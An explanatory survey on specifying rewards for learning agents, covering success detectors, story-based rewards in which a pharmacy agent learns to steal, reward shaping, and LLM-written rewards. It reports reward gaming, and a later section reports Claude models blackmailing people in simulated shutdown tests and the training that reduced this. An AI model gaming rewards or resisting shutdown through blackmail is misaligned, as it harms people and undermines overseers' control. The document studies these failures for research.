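| Detector | One type of robot arm (268 attempts) | Other labs and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

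The comparison between detectors is not quite fair, because RoboJev-27B received at least ten images per attempt and the others received four. The drop from one column to the next is more informative, since it affects all of them. A designer who tested a detector only on the robot arm would expect about one error in fifteen and might get one in five elsewhere. Some recordings don't show whether the attempt succeeded. A person labelled 200 videos from public collections for the same study and found 65 too ambiguous to count as a success or a failure.

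Detectors that read text have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that checked solutions to mathematics problems and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones while rejecting 16.2% of the right ones. Researchers have also got language models to approve an answer that consisted only of a colon. Another model that Gupta and Joshi cite erred more towards rejection, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

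None of these studies tested events from stories. Stories may be harder in one respect, because they need a verdict on each event, whereas a robot's task needs only one at the end. If a detector catches each event 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will catch every event in an eight-event story in only 43% of runs. The agent can sometimes repeat a missed event, but not one such as handing over money that it no longer has.

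### Choosing a cut-off today

A yes-or-no question to a model still involves a threshold, which by default is the point where "yes" becomes more likely than "no". In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this default against 40 robot attempts they had labelled by hand. The model accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false detections.

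They also had to define success for each task. A book counted as open if its cover had passed a set angle, and scooping snacks counted as success if a minimum amount was scooped and most of it ended up in the bowl. These are thresholds too, and a better model wouldn't remove the need for them, because they express what the designer wants.

Another approach is to leave the cut-off alone and reword the question. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues first show why the default wording isn't enough. In a task that involved fitting a nut, an agent earned more and more reward from the detector without ever succeeding. Their method, Demo2Reward, has a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and tests each version on a few demonstrations, cut into clips that end before or after success. For a task in which a robot moves a can, three demonstrations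 gave these results:

| Instruction | False detections | Missed successes | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Rewritten | 0% | 31.2% | 0.69 |

The rewritten instruction scores slightly worse on J, but agents trained with it succeeded more often, which fits the evidence that false detections do more damage. The reported error rates may be too low, because they come from the same clips that Demo2Reward used to choose the wording.

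Demo2Reward also uses a weight that a person had to choose. It scores each wording as the share of unsuccessful clips it rejects plus 0.01 times the share of successful clips it accepts. Rejecting one percentage point more of the unsuccessful clips therefore raises the score as much as accepting all of the successful clips instead of none. A wording that makes the model always answer "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers after reaching such a wording, so they ran several searches and kept the best result.

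A threshold that works in one setting may also fail in another. Chen used 0.5 throughout. On the familiar robot arm, RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. For other labs and robots, the gap was about 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low. Chen suggests choosing the threshold for a new setting using labelled examples from it.

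Huang and colleagues set the threshold more systematically. They collect examples of true matches, decide what share they are willing to miss, and set the threshold accordingly. With 20 true matches and a tolerance of 10%, for instance, the threshold would be the third-lowest score, so that 18 pass. Designers can then choose a miss rate, which they can understand, instead of guessing at a similarity score, but somebody has to collect true matches for each new setting. The procedure also doesn't limit false matches, so "John sees Sally" will still pass if it scores as high against showing the gun as the true matches do.

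## Setting the size of each reward

Even if the detector never makes a mistake, someone still has to decide how many points each event earns, because a story about a trip to the pharmacy contains the steps but no figure for how much better paying is than stealing. Harrison and colleagues tested this part of Quixote in Pharmacy World. They wrote the stories themselves and connected the events to the agent's actions by hand, so errors in collecting, grouping and matching could not affect the first results.

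### The numbers in the pharmacy study

The 213 stories produced a trajectory tree with 827 nodes. Reaching a new node earned a base reward of 10, multiplied by the share of stories that contained that node's event, and every other step earned −1. The agent trained for 200,000 runs without discounting (γ = 1). Harrison and colleagues kept these values because they produced acceptable behaviour. They wrote that the base reward was probably specific to this domain, and left setting it automatically to future work.

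In Pharmacy World, a medical examination doesn't produce a prescription a quarter of the time, so the trained agent needs a plan for each outcome. It goes to the clinic first. If it gets a prescription there, it goes to the bank, buys the strong drugs at the pharmacy, and goes home. If it doesn't, it tries the doctor's office after the bank. If that fails too, it buys the weak drugs. All three routes fit the stories, and none involves stealing.

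Harrison and colleagues treat these weights as a measure of importance, but a common event isn't always an important one. In the toy corpus of three stories, the strong-drug route earns 43.3 points before step costs and the weak-drug route earns 33.3, so the agent will accept a detour of up to nine unrewarded steps to see a doctor. Adding two more stories identical to C, in which someone buys weak drugs, raises the weight of "buy weak drugs" to 3/5 and lowers the weights of "get prescription" and "buy strong drugs" to 2/5. The strong-drug route then earns 38 points and the weak-drug route 36, so the agent will choose the weak drugs if seeing a doctor takes a detour of three steps. The agent's choice can change because two more people described the shorter errand, even though nobody changed their mind about which drugs are better.

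### How the agent looked to other people

Harrison and colleagues then had 83 people watch pairs of replays online and judge which agent behaved in a more humanlike way, for a total of 199 comparisons. One replay in each pair showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either a baseline agent, rewarded only for coming home with drugs of either kind, or a "human" agent. The researchers built the human agent by having three people play through the errand and scripting what most of them did.

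| Examinations | Other agent | Chose Quixote | Chose the other | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | Baseline | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First fails | Baseline | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both fail | Baseline | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| First succeeds | Human | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First fails | Human | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both fail | Human | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote clearly beat the baseline. It lost to the human agent whenever an examination failed. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents acted identically, yet 12 of the 33 participants still named one of them as more humanlike, so the votes are fairly noisy.

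The difference in the other two conditions comes from the order of the errands. After a failed examination, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else. The Quixote agent went to the bank in between because that saved steps. The stories allowed this order, so the penalty of 1 per step determined the agent's choice, and the participants noticed the result. Harrison and colleagues suggest adding a general rule that favours finishing one task before starting the next. That might well work, but a designer would have to supply one more preference.

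### When stealing pays better

The researchers next deliberately broke the connection between events and actions. In the first test, they removed single events from the tree to simulate the software finding no matching action, then retrained the agent. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs".

All three events have an unrewarded alternative that takes less work. The agent must ask for the drugs before buying them, but it can pick them up without asking. Once the purchase earns no reward, asking only adds work. The toy pharmacy suggested that removing the reward for withdrawing money could lead to theft, and this experiment confirms it.

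The second test used word2vec to match events to actions, so one event could match several actions. This was often harmless. For example, "Go to pharmacy" matched both entering and leaving the pharmacy, but the agent can never do both from the same place. But "Buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, and the agent stole again unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step.

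A short calculation shows how much is enough. Let R be the base reward, c the cost of an unrewarded step, and w_buy and w_take the weights on the two matched actions. Picking up the drugs earns R·w_take. Buying them earns R·w_buy − c, because the agent has to ask first. Without discounting, buying wins when

R(w_buy − w_take) > c

Suppose R = 10 and c = 1, as in the study; the weights here are invented. If buying has a weight of 0.80 and taking has a weight of 0.75, the left side is 0.5 and the agent steals. If buying has a weight of 0.90 instead, the left side is 1.5 and the agent pays.

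The inequality also shows two cases in which increasing the reward for "buying", the natural first repair, has no effect. Under the study's own weighting, both actions match the same event, so they get the same weight. The left side is then 0, and the agent steals however large the base reward is. The same happens when an event is missing, because both weights are 0.

Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each reward by the confidence of the match, as the bank-robbery version of Quixote does. The gap between the two weights then depends on word similarity. "Purchase" happens to be closer to "buy" than "pick up" is. If a programmer had labelled the honest action "hand cash to pharmacist", it might have scored lower than picking up, and then no positive base reward would have made the agent pay.

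The values also depend on each other. With R at 30, the weights of 0.80 and 0.75 would be good enough. With R at 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, even weights of 0.90 and 0.75 fail, because buying the drugs takes one step longer and is worth 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1, compared with 7.5 for stealing them immediately. Changing the discount factor to speed up training could therefore make an agent that buys the drugs start stealing them, even if the stories and rewards stay the same.

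Harrison and colleagues conclude that where an unacceptable alternative exists, the reward parameters must be "precisely tuned". To tune them, a designer has to know that the environment permits theft, how many steps it saves, and which events compete with it. Someone who knows this could also write a penalty for theft directly. The stories still help elsewhere, since most of the removed events made no difference, but they help least where the agent has an incentive to misbehave.

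### Rewards for repeatable events

A reward can be the right size and still fail if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle on a line of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

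Quixote's trajectory tree prevents endless gains of this kind, because each node gives its reward only once per run. In the toy tree, no run can collect more than 43.3 points.

But the tree doesn't ensure that the right behaviour gets the most reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour gets the most.

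### What potential-based shaping would guarantee

There is a way of adding rewards that never changes which behaviour wins. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives, in addition to the task's own reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. In the bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, a move forward still adds 3 but a move back now subtracts 3, so a round trip gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such additions leave the best policy unchanged. Without further assumptions about the environment, they showed, any other reward added for moving between states may change it.

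The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions come to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential in the middle of the run appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the usual rule for tasks that end is to set the potential of every end state to 0. Every completed run from the same start then receives the same total, −Φ(s_0), whatever the agent did on the way.

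This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, which makes the method attractive when a machine supplies them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential function during training without biasing the agent towards a worse policy. Poor potentials can still make learning difficult. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, where the potential is based on distance to the goal. When the agent is halfway there, shaping adds at most 0.12 for a step forward but 0.5 for a step into the lava, because death is an end state with a potential of 0. Over the whole run, death and success receive the same shaping total, so only the task's own reward separates them.

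That property is a problem for a story reward. Suppose the designer of the toy pharmacy turned Quixote's rewards into potentials by setting the potential at each node to the points earned so far. Without discounting, an agent following story A would receive 10 for leaving the house, 6.7 for the prescription, 10 for the money and 6.7 for the drugs. It would then lose all 33.3 points on arriving home, which is an end state. The thief's added rewards would also sum to 0. The two agents' totals would therefore differ only in the task reward and the step penalties, which favour theft.

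Story rewards are supposed to change the best policy. The story in *Story Shaping*, for instance, was meant to make the man in *9:05* shower even though he could win without it. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so with it the story could have helped the agent learn, but could not have made a longer morning with a shower better than a shorter one without it. Quixote has no separate task reward whose best policy could be preserved, because the story supplies the whole reward function.

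Story rewards therefore lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. A badly chosen number mostly slows training under potential-based shaping, but in a story reward it can make theft the highest-reward policy, so the designer needs some other way to check the numbers.

### Checking the numbers against preferences

One way is to ask people which of two runs they prefer and see whether the reward function agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC:

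TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and can be computed without knowing the "true" reward function.

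Their driving example shows why the sizes matter as well as the order. The reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but otherwise agrees with the reward function's ranking, the two rankings differ on one of the six possible pairs among the three outcomes and the risky trip. The TAC is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To remove the disagreement, the designer would have to lower the crash reward below −90.

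A story might well convey that arriving is better than staying at home and that crashing is worse than either, but it's hard to see how it would convey the figure of 90.

People who write rewards by hand also struggle to set their sizes, so the difficulty doesn't come only from using stories. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. The researchers had already chosen the eight quantities that the reward depended on, so participants only had to set the weights. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips, saw which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

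Experts who saw only the total reward for each clip made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. Those who also saw the TAC made 44 adjustments, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Still, the experts needed dozens of adjustments to set eight numbers, even when someone else had done the rest of the design.

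### Can detailed prose settle the trade-offs?

Perhaps the problem lies in how little a story contains. A longer text that spelled out what matters and by how much might be enough for a language model to set the numbers. A method from September 2026 called EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification) provides a test of this, although it doesn't use stories. EARS builds a reward function without running the agent in its environment at all:

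1. Two copies of a language model, one playing the person with a stake in the outcome and the other a facilitator, discuss what matters in the task. They keep the objectives that the available data can measure and write each one as a short piece of code. The result is a small set of features, such as the amount of insulin used.
2. The program invents pairs of outcomes, each described only by its total on every feature. The two outcomes in a pair differ on at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.
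3. A judge picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program finds weights for the features that fit these choices.

The judge can be a person, a known reward function, or a language model that has read a description of what the person wants. The language model version is relevant to the question about prose. The researchers compared it with direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same description and writes the reward function, including its weights, in one go.

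They simulated insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, lockdown rules in a pandemic, and automated cars on a motorway. Each simulation had two known reward functions to recover, so the researchers could calculate the TAC between the learned reward and the known one. They also prepared two descriptions of each reward function. The *realistic* description resembles what a careful person might write, for example that if two strategies give similar blood sugar, the agent should choose the one that uses less insulin. A language model wrote the *privileged* description from the code of the known reward function, spelling out the trade-offs, often as exact ratios.

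These are average scores over three repetitions:

| Known objective | Direct prompting, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct prompting, privileged | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: financial cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdown: illness, strictness and stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Motorway: speed, distance and comfort | 0.27 | near 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
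| Motorway: average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct prompting did very well when the objective was average speed, which involves no trade-offs. It also did well on the financial cost of insulin treatment, where the privileged description stated that a unit of insulin costs about 2.5 times as much as one time step of low blood sugar, and the simulator reports both quantities directly.

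The first insulin objective was much harder. Its privileged description also gave an exact exchange rate, one unit of insulin for one unit of "squared transformed glucose risk", but left out the formula for that risk. A model that guesses a different formula will get the trade-off wrong even if it applies the rate correctly, which may explain part of the low score. The missing formula doesn't explain why the fuller description failed to help with the motorway, where direct prompting scored only 0.17 even though the description included how the speed score and the two penalties compare.

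EARS did much better than direct prompting on the first insulin objective, scoring 0.84 against 0.21. The language was evidently clear enough for judging which of two outcomes was better, even though it was too vague to produce good weights in one go. But EARS isn't reliable. Neither method produced a useful reward function for the three-part motorway objective. On the sixth objective, a lockdown policy that also penalises tightening the rules while infections are low, EARS scored just 0.32 with the privileged description, and direct prompting did worse.

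Choosing the weights is also harder when the features describe the environment poorly. In a separate test with simulated preferences, the researchers skipped the discussion between the language models and drew the imagined outcomes from the simulator's raw variables. Scores on the two insulin objectives fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Many of the raw variables have nothing to do with the objective, and the program wasted comparisons on them.

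Comparisons could in principle supply what the pharmacy stories lacked, because each answer sets a condition on the weights. If someone prefers buying the drugs to taking them, despite the extra step, then R(w_buy − w_take) must exceed c. With enough answers, a program can look for weights that satisfy all the conditions at once, which is how EARS works when the judge makes no mistakes.

But someone first has to compare the honest purchase with the theft, which none of the storytellers would have thought to mention. The comparisons also take work. EARS used 1,000 error-free preferences or 2,000 noisy ones in tests where a known reward function supplied the judgments. No one has yet tested it with human judges. The EARS paper leaves open whether people can sensibly compare imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

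## Replacing event matching with a model trained on stories

The pharmacy stories described only the proper way to run the errand, but other stories also show bad behaviour. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, puts two characters in the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each panel comes labelled as good or bad behaviour.

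*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used the strip to train a classifier that labels a single sentence about someone's conduct as *normative*, meaning that the conduct fits what a society expects, or *non-normative*. A pipeline built on such a classifier scores each action directly, so it needs no plots, trajectory tree or search for the action that matches an event. The same classifier could in principle work in a pharmacy, a post office or a playground.

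### Training on the strip

Manners have changed since the strip began, so the researchers used only panels from 1995 to 2017. They replaced the characters' names with pronouns, since otherwise the classifier could look for "Goofus". This left 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing. The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% before it had trained on the strip. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the strip's labels only 81.8% of the time, so the classifier had probably learned some habits of this strip as well as manners in general.

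The researchers then tried it on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and on fan-written summaries of science fiction. Five workers labelled each event, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed. That removed about 40% of the events, including many of the hard cases.

The table shows the best accuracy on what remained. The first column of figures is the score of a program that always gives the more common label. This score follows from the reported precision and recall.

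| Text | Always the more common label | Trained on the strip only | Trained further on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the classifier trained on the strip was no more accurate than always choosing the more common label. It had still learned something that carried over, because it found just over half of the events with the rarer label, which always choosing the common one would miss. But BERT did best on *Plotto* and another language model, XLNet, did best on science fiction, so a designer with no labelled examples from the new setting couldn't have known which to use.

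### Combining the score with a task

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) connected the classifier to agents with tasks to do. They report that it was 83% and 85% accurate on unfamiliar text, which is closer to the 2019 results after further training. Each task keeps its own hand-written reward, as in *Story Shaping*, and the classifier adds a general leaning towards accepted conduct, called the *normative prior*.

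For each action, the classifier returns two numbers: L_norm, its confidence that the action is normative, and L_non, its confidence that it isn't. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by L_norm.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by (L_norm − L_non).
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. The agent's own network gives every available action a score, and GG-shaped multiplies that score by (L_norm − L_non) before the agent chooses.

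In three small text worlds, they compared these agents with a baseline trained on the task reward alone, averaging the results over five training runs. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than asking questions and talking the robber into surrendering. The baseline learned the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful one almost every time. GG-shaped did so less consistently. All four agents earned the maximum task reward.

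Clerk World gave the opposite ranking. The agent works in a post office and earns rewards for stamping forms, and each time it helps a customer or colleague it loses the reward for one form. GG-pos and GG-mix helped almost nobody. The formulas suggest a reason. If helping earns no task reward, multiplying that zero by any score still gives zero. GG-shaped helped far more often, but its task score was only about 40% of the highest observed. Whether that is too much to give up depends on the purpose of the post office, which the classifier has no information about.

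In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or interrupt teammates. About 40% of the counted actions by GG-pos and GG-shaped were normative. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper counts any action as normative if it is off the shortest route and doesn't make the task fail. Read literally, this definition includes annoying a teammate. The Superhero result is more convincing because it compares peaceful actions with violent ones.

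Multiplication can also go wrong when the task reward is negative. If GG-mix were applied to Quixote's penalty of −1 per step and the classifier gave stealing a negative score, the product would be positive, and the agent would be rewarded for stealing. The designer still has to set the scale and sign of the task reward with the classifier's scores in mind.

### Putting actions into words

The classifier needs sentences, but the game supplies only commands such as "take money". Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 online workers to describe how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action, and kept three descriptions per action. They did this so that their own wording wouldn't tilt the results. These are the classifier's average confidences for some of the actions:

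| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | +0.155 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Annoying teammates scored nearly as well as helping them, and walking south scored worse than beating someone up. Shooting the robbers scored slightly better than persuading them to surrender. These averages make the agents' peaceful behavior in Superhero World look fragile, and a further experiment supports that. The researchers trained GG-mix agents separately on each of the three sets of descriptions. With two sets, the agents strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, they mixed peaceful and violent ones, although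 the world, the task reward and the classifier were the same.

Someone still has to choose the words, but now for these descriptions instead of Quixote's action labels. The wording matters at least as much here, because a badly worded description can make a good action score as a bad one.

### The same act in two settings

The sentence "He took the money" fits both an agent that picks up cash the teller has counted out and one that empties the drawer while the teller is away, just as the single "has money" event does in Pharmacy World. The classifier gives both the same score, and more training on comic strips wouldn't change that, because the sentence is the same in both cases. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that whether an act is appropriate may depend on earlier events, and that their classifier ignores anything outside the sentence.

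A longer description would help, since "He took the money the teller handed him" and "He took the money while nobody was looking" could well get different scores. But the workers wrote a small set of descriptions for each action before training, so the wording couldn't reflect what the agent had just done. To produce the right sentence, someone would have to write a program that tracks whether the teller handed over the cash.

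A current language model can read a full record of what happened instead of one sentence, but its verdict can still change depending on what else it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether chatbot responses broke given rules. One response called melatonin generally safe for a 10-year-old, suggested trying it for a few weeks and never mentioned a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this response broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the response against a larger set of rules that included the same one.

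The inconsistency was almost always towards leniency, and it grew with the number of rules. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A designer who replaces the comic-strip classifier with a modern judge therefore has to decide how many norms it should check at once, and that choice affects which violations the agent can commit without penalty.

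### Reusing one set of labels

Despite these weaknesses, the classifier can be reused across tasks, whereas Quixote needs a new set of stories for every kind of errand. Frazier and colleagues trained their classifier once, on labels that the strip's creators had already supplied, and Al Nahian and colleagues used it in three worlds without collecting stories about clerks or superheroes. The effort of building the classifier is therefore spread over every task that uses it. Each new world still needs a task reward and a set of descriptions, as well as some labelled examples if accuracy is to be well above that in the first two columns of the earlier table.

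Reuse also applies one set of norms to every task. The strip teaches manners to American children, and both papers say that another society would need its own texts. Al Nahian and colleagues add that suitable collections are uncommon. Someone also has to judge whether the manners suit each task. For example, a rule against interrupting people is sound in a team meeting, but a robot should break it to warn people about a fire.

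### Training the language model itself

When the agent is a language model, stories can shape its behavior without any score for individual actions. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in simulated tests. In one scenario, the model reads a company's email and learns that the model faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that the model was treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in science fiction often do.

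They therefore had a language model write stories about AIs that behave well, and trained Claude to predict the next word in them, as it had first done with ordinary text. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included the character's reasoning as well as its actions. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents on Claude's intended values, the rates of blackmail and other misconduct in the tests fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With the best reported mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

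The stories may not have caused all of the smaller reduction, since adding them also added text, and the researchers found that more documents alone lowered the blackmail rate. They are also unsure which features of the stories matter. They emphasised psychological health, but write that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

A related experiment suggests that training examples work better when they include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the refusals in terms of values, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, reduced misconduct equally well.

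Nobody had to name an event, write a detection predicate, pick a threshold or decide how many points to give for not blackmailing. But Kutasov and colleagues stress that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, which comes later and still needs rewards.

### Choosing the texts

The stories follow Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, so the choice of norms moves into that document. The instructions for generating text involve more choices. For the document collection, they cover the types of document, the range of opinions about the constitution, and even which common names to avoid. A model then rewrites each draft. In the set about ethical advice, leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%, so this apparently editorial step accounted for most of the reduction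 in misconduct.

The explanation attached to a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two identical models on texts that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, one citing pro-American values and the other affordability. They then trained both models to state those preferences. The first model went on to favour pro-American policies and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion, a difference that a designer who tested only their cheese preferences would have missed.

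### Auditing the result

Harrison and colleagues could watch their agent in Pharmacy World and see it steal. A general-purpose language model acts in too many settings to watch them all, so someone has to choose which ones to test, and that choice is easy to get wrong. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

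Evidence on how far good behaviour spreads beyond the training situations is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations improved a model on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. But Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both reports can be true, because benchmarks cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

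A trained language model is also harder to repair. A designer can restore an event that is missing from Quixote's tree, but the model has no such entry to restore. Kutasov and colleagues form a hypothesis about the cause of a problem, test it on experimental models, and evaluate new training texts with a test they have kept separate. They then apply the best fix to a full training run and watch for side effects.

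## Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can write a reward function as ordinary program code from a few sentences of plain text. It chooses the events, writes the detection predicates and sets the numbers. A designer can then read the code and correct a faulty line, which isn't possible when a trained language model itself misbehaves. This is the strongest current case that specification effort falls rather than only moves.

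In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, at least for teams of agents. They imagine robots assembling furniture in a warehouse. An engineer has to decide how many points to give for picking up a screw, how many to deduct for a collision, and how to divide the credit when two robots lift a tabletop together. After weeks of tuning, the robots learn to earn points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

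Su and colleagues would replace the numbers with a description such as "collaborate efficiently". A language model can fill in what efficient collaboration generally involves, including smooth handovers and little duplicated work, so it may reward things the engineer would have forgotten. The same description works for two robots or twenty. If the robots find a loophole, the model can revise the reward without an engineer having to diagnose the problem. People with no technical training can also read and approve a description more easily than a list of weights.

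Eureka, a system from 2023, uses GPT-4 to write reward functions from a simulator's code and a task description. Its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks. A similar system, Text2Reward, matched or beat expert rewards on most of its 17 tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026).

Language models can also repair badly chosen weights. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from a reward in which the weight on energy use was 500 times too large. The language model read summaries of the training results, adjusted the weights, and met the user's requirements after 5.2 rounds on average. Unlike the model in the EARS experiments, which set weights poorly from a description alone, this one had training results and numerical targets supplied by people, such as zero violations of a constraint.

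These systems start from task descriptions, not stories. One objective in Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, taken from Eureka, is to make a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. Success with such objectives shows that a model can turn a description into a working reward, but not that a story about an ordinary errand contains the information needed to write one. A designer could put the pharmacy stories into the same kind of prompt, but none of these studies tried it.

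Su and colleagues also acknowledge that few demonstrations involve teams of agents. They propose five experiments, one of which would test whether their approach reduces engineering effort as the team grows.

### A reward for a key, a door and a goal

DoorKey-8×8 is a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game gives a reward only at the goal. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to add rewards along the way. This is a simplified version of one of its first attempts, with comments marking the choices it made:

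```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    r = reward                      # keep the game's own reward
    text = info["event_text"].lower()

    # Event: getting the key. Test: a phrase in the game's text.
    # Size: 0.2. Limit: once per run.
    if "picked up key" in text and not state.get("key"):
        r += 0.2
        state["key"] = True

    # Event: opening the door. Size: 0.25. Limit: once per run.
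    if "opened door" in text and not state.get("door"):
        r += 0.25
        state["door"] = True

    # Event: still holding the key. Size: 0.01. Limit: none.
    if state.get("key") and not state.get("door"):
        r += 0.01

    # Event: running late. Cut-off: 80% of the time. Size: -0.02.
    if info["step_count"] > 0.8 * info["max_steps"]:
        r -= 0.02

    return r, state
```

The variable `state` does part of what Quixote's trajectory tree does, because it stops the agent from collecting the key reward twice. The code doesn't check the order of events, but it doesn't need to, since the agent can't open the locked door without the key.

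The reward for holding the key was a mistake, because an agent that carries the key for 100 steps collects 1 point, four times the reward for opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of 500 attempts at the task.

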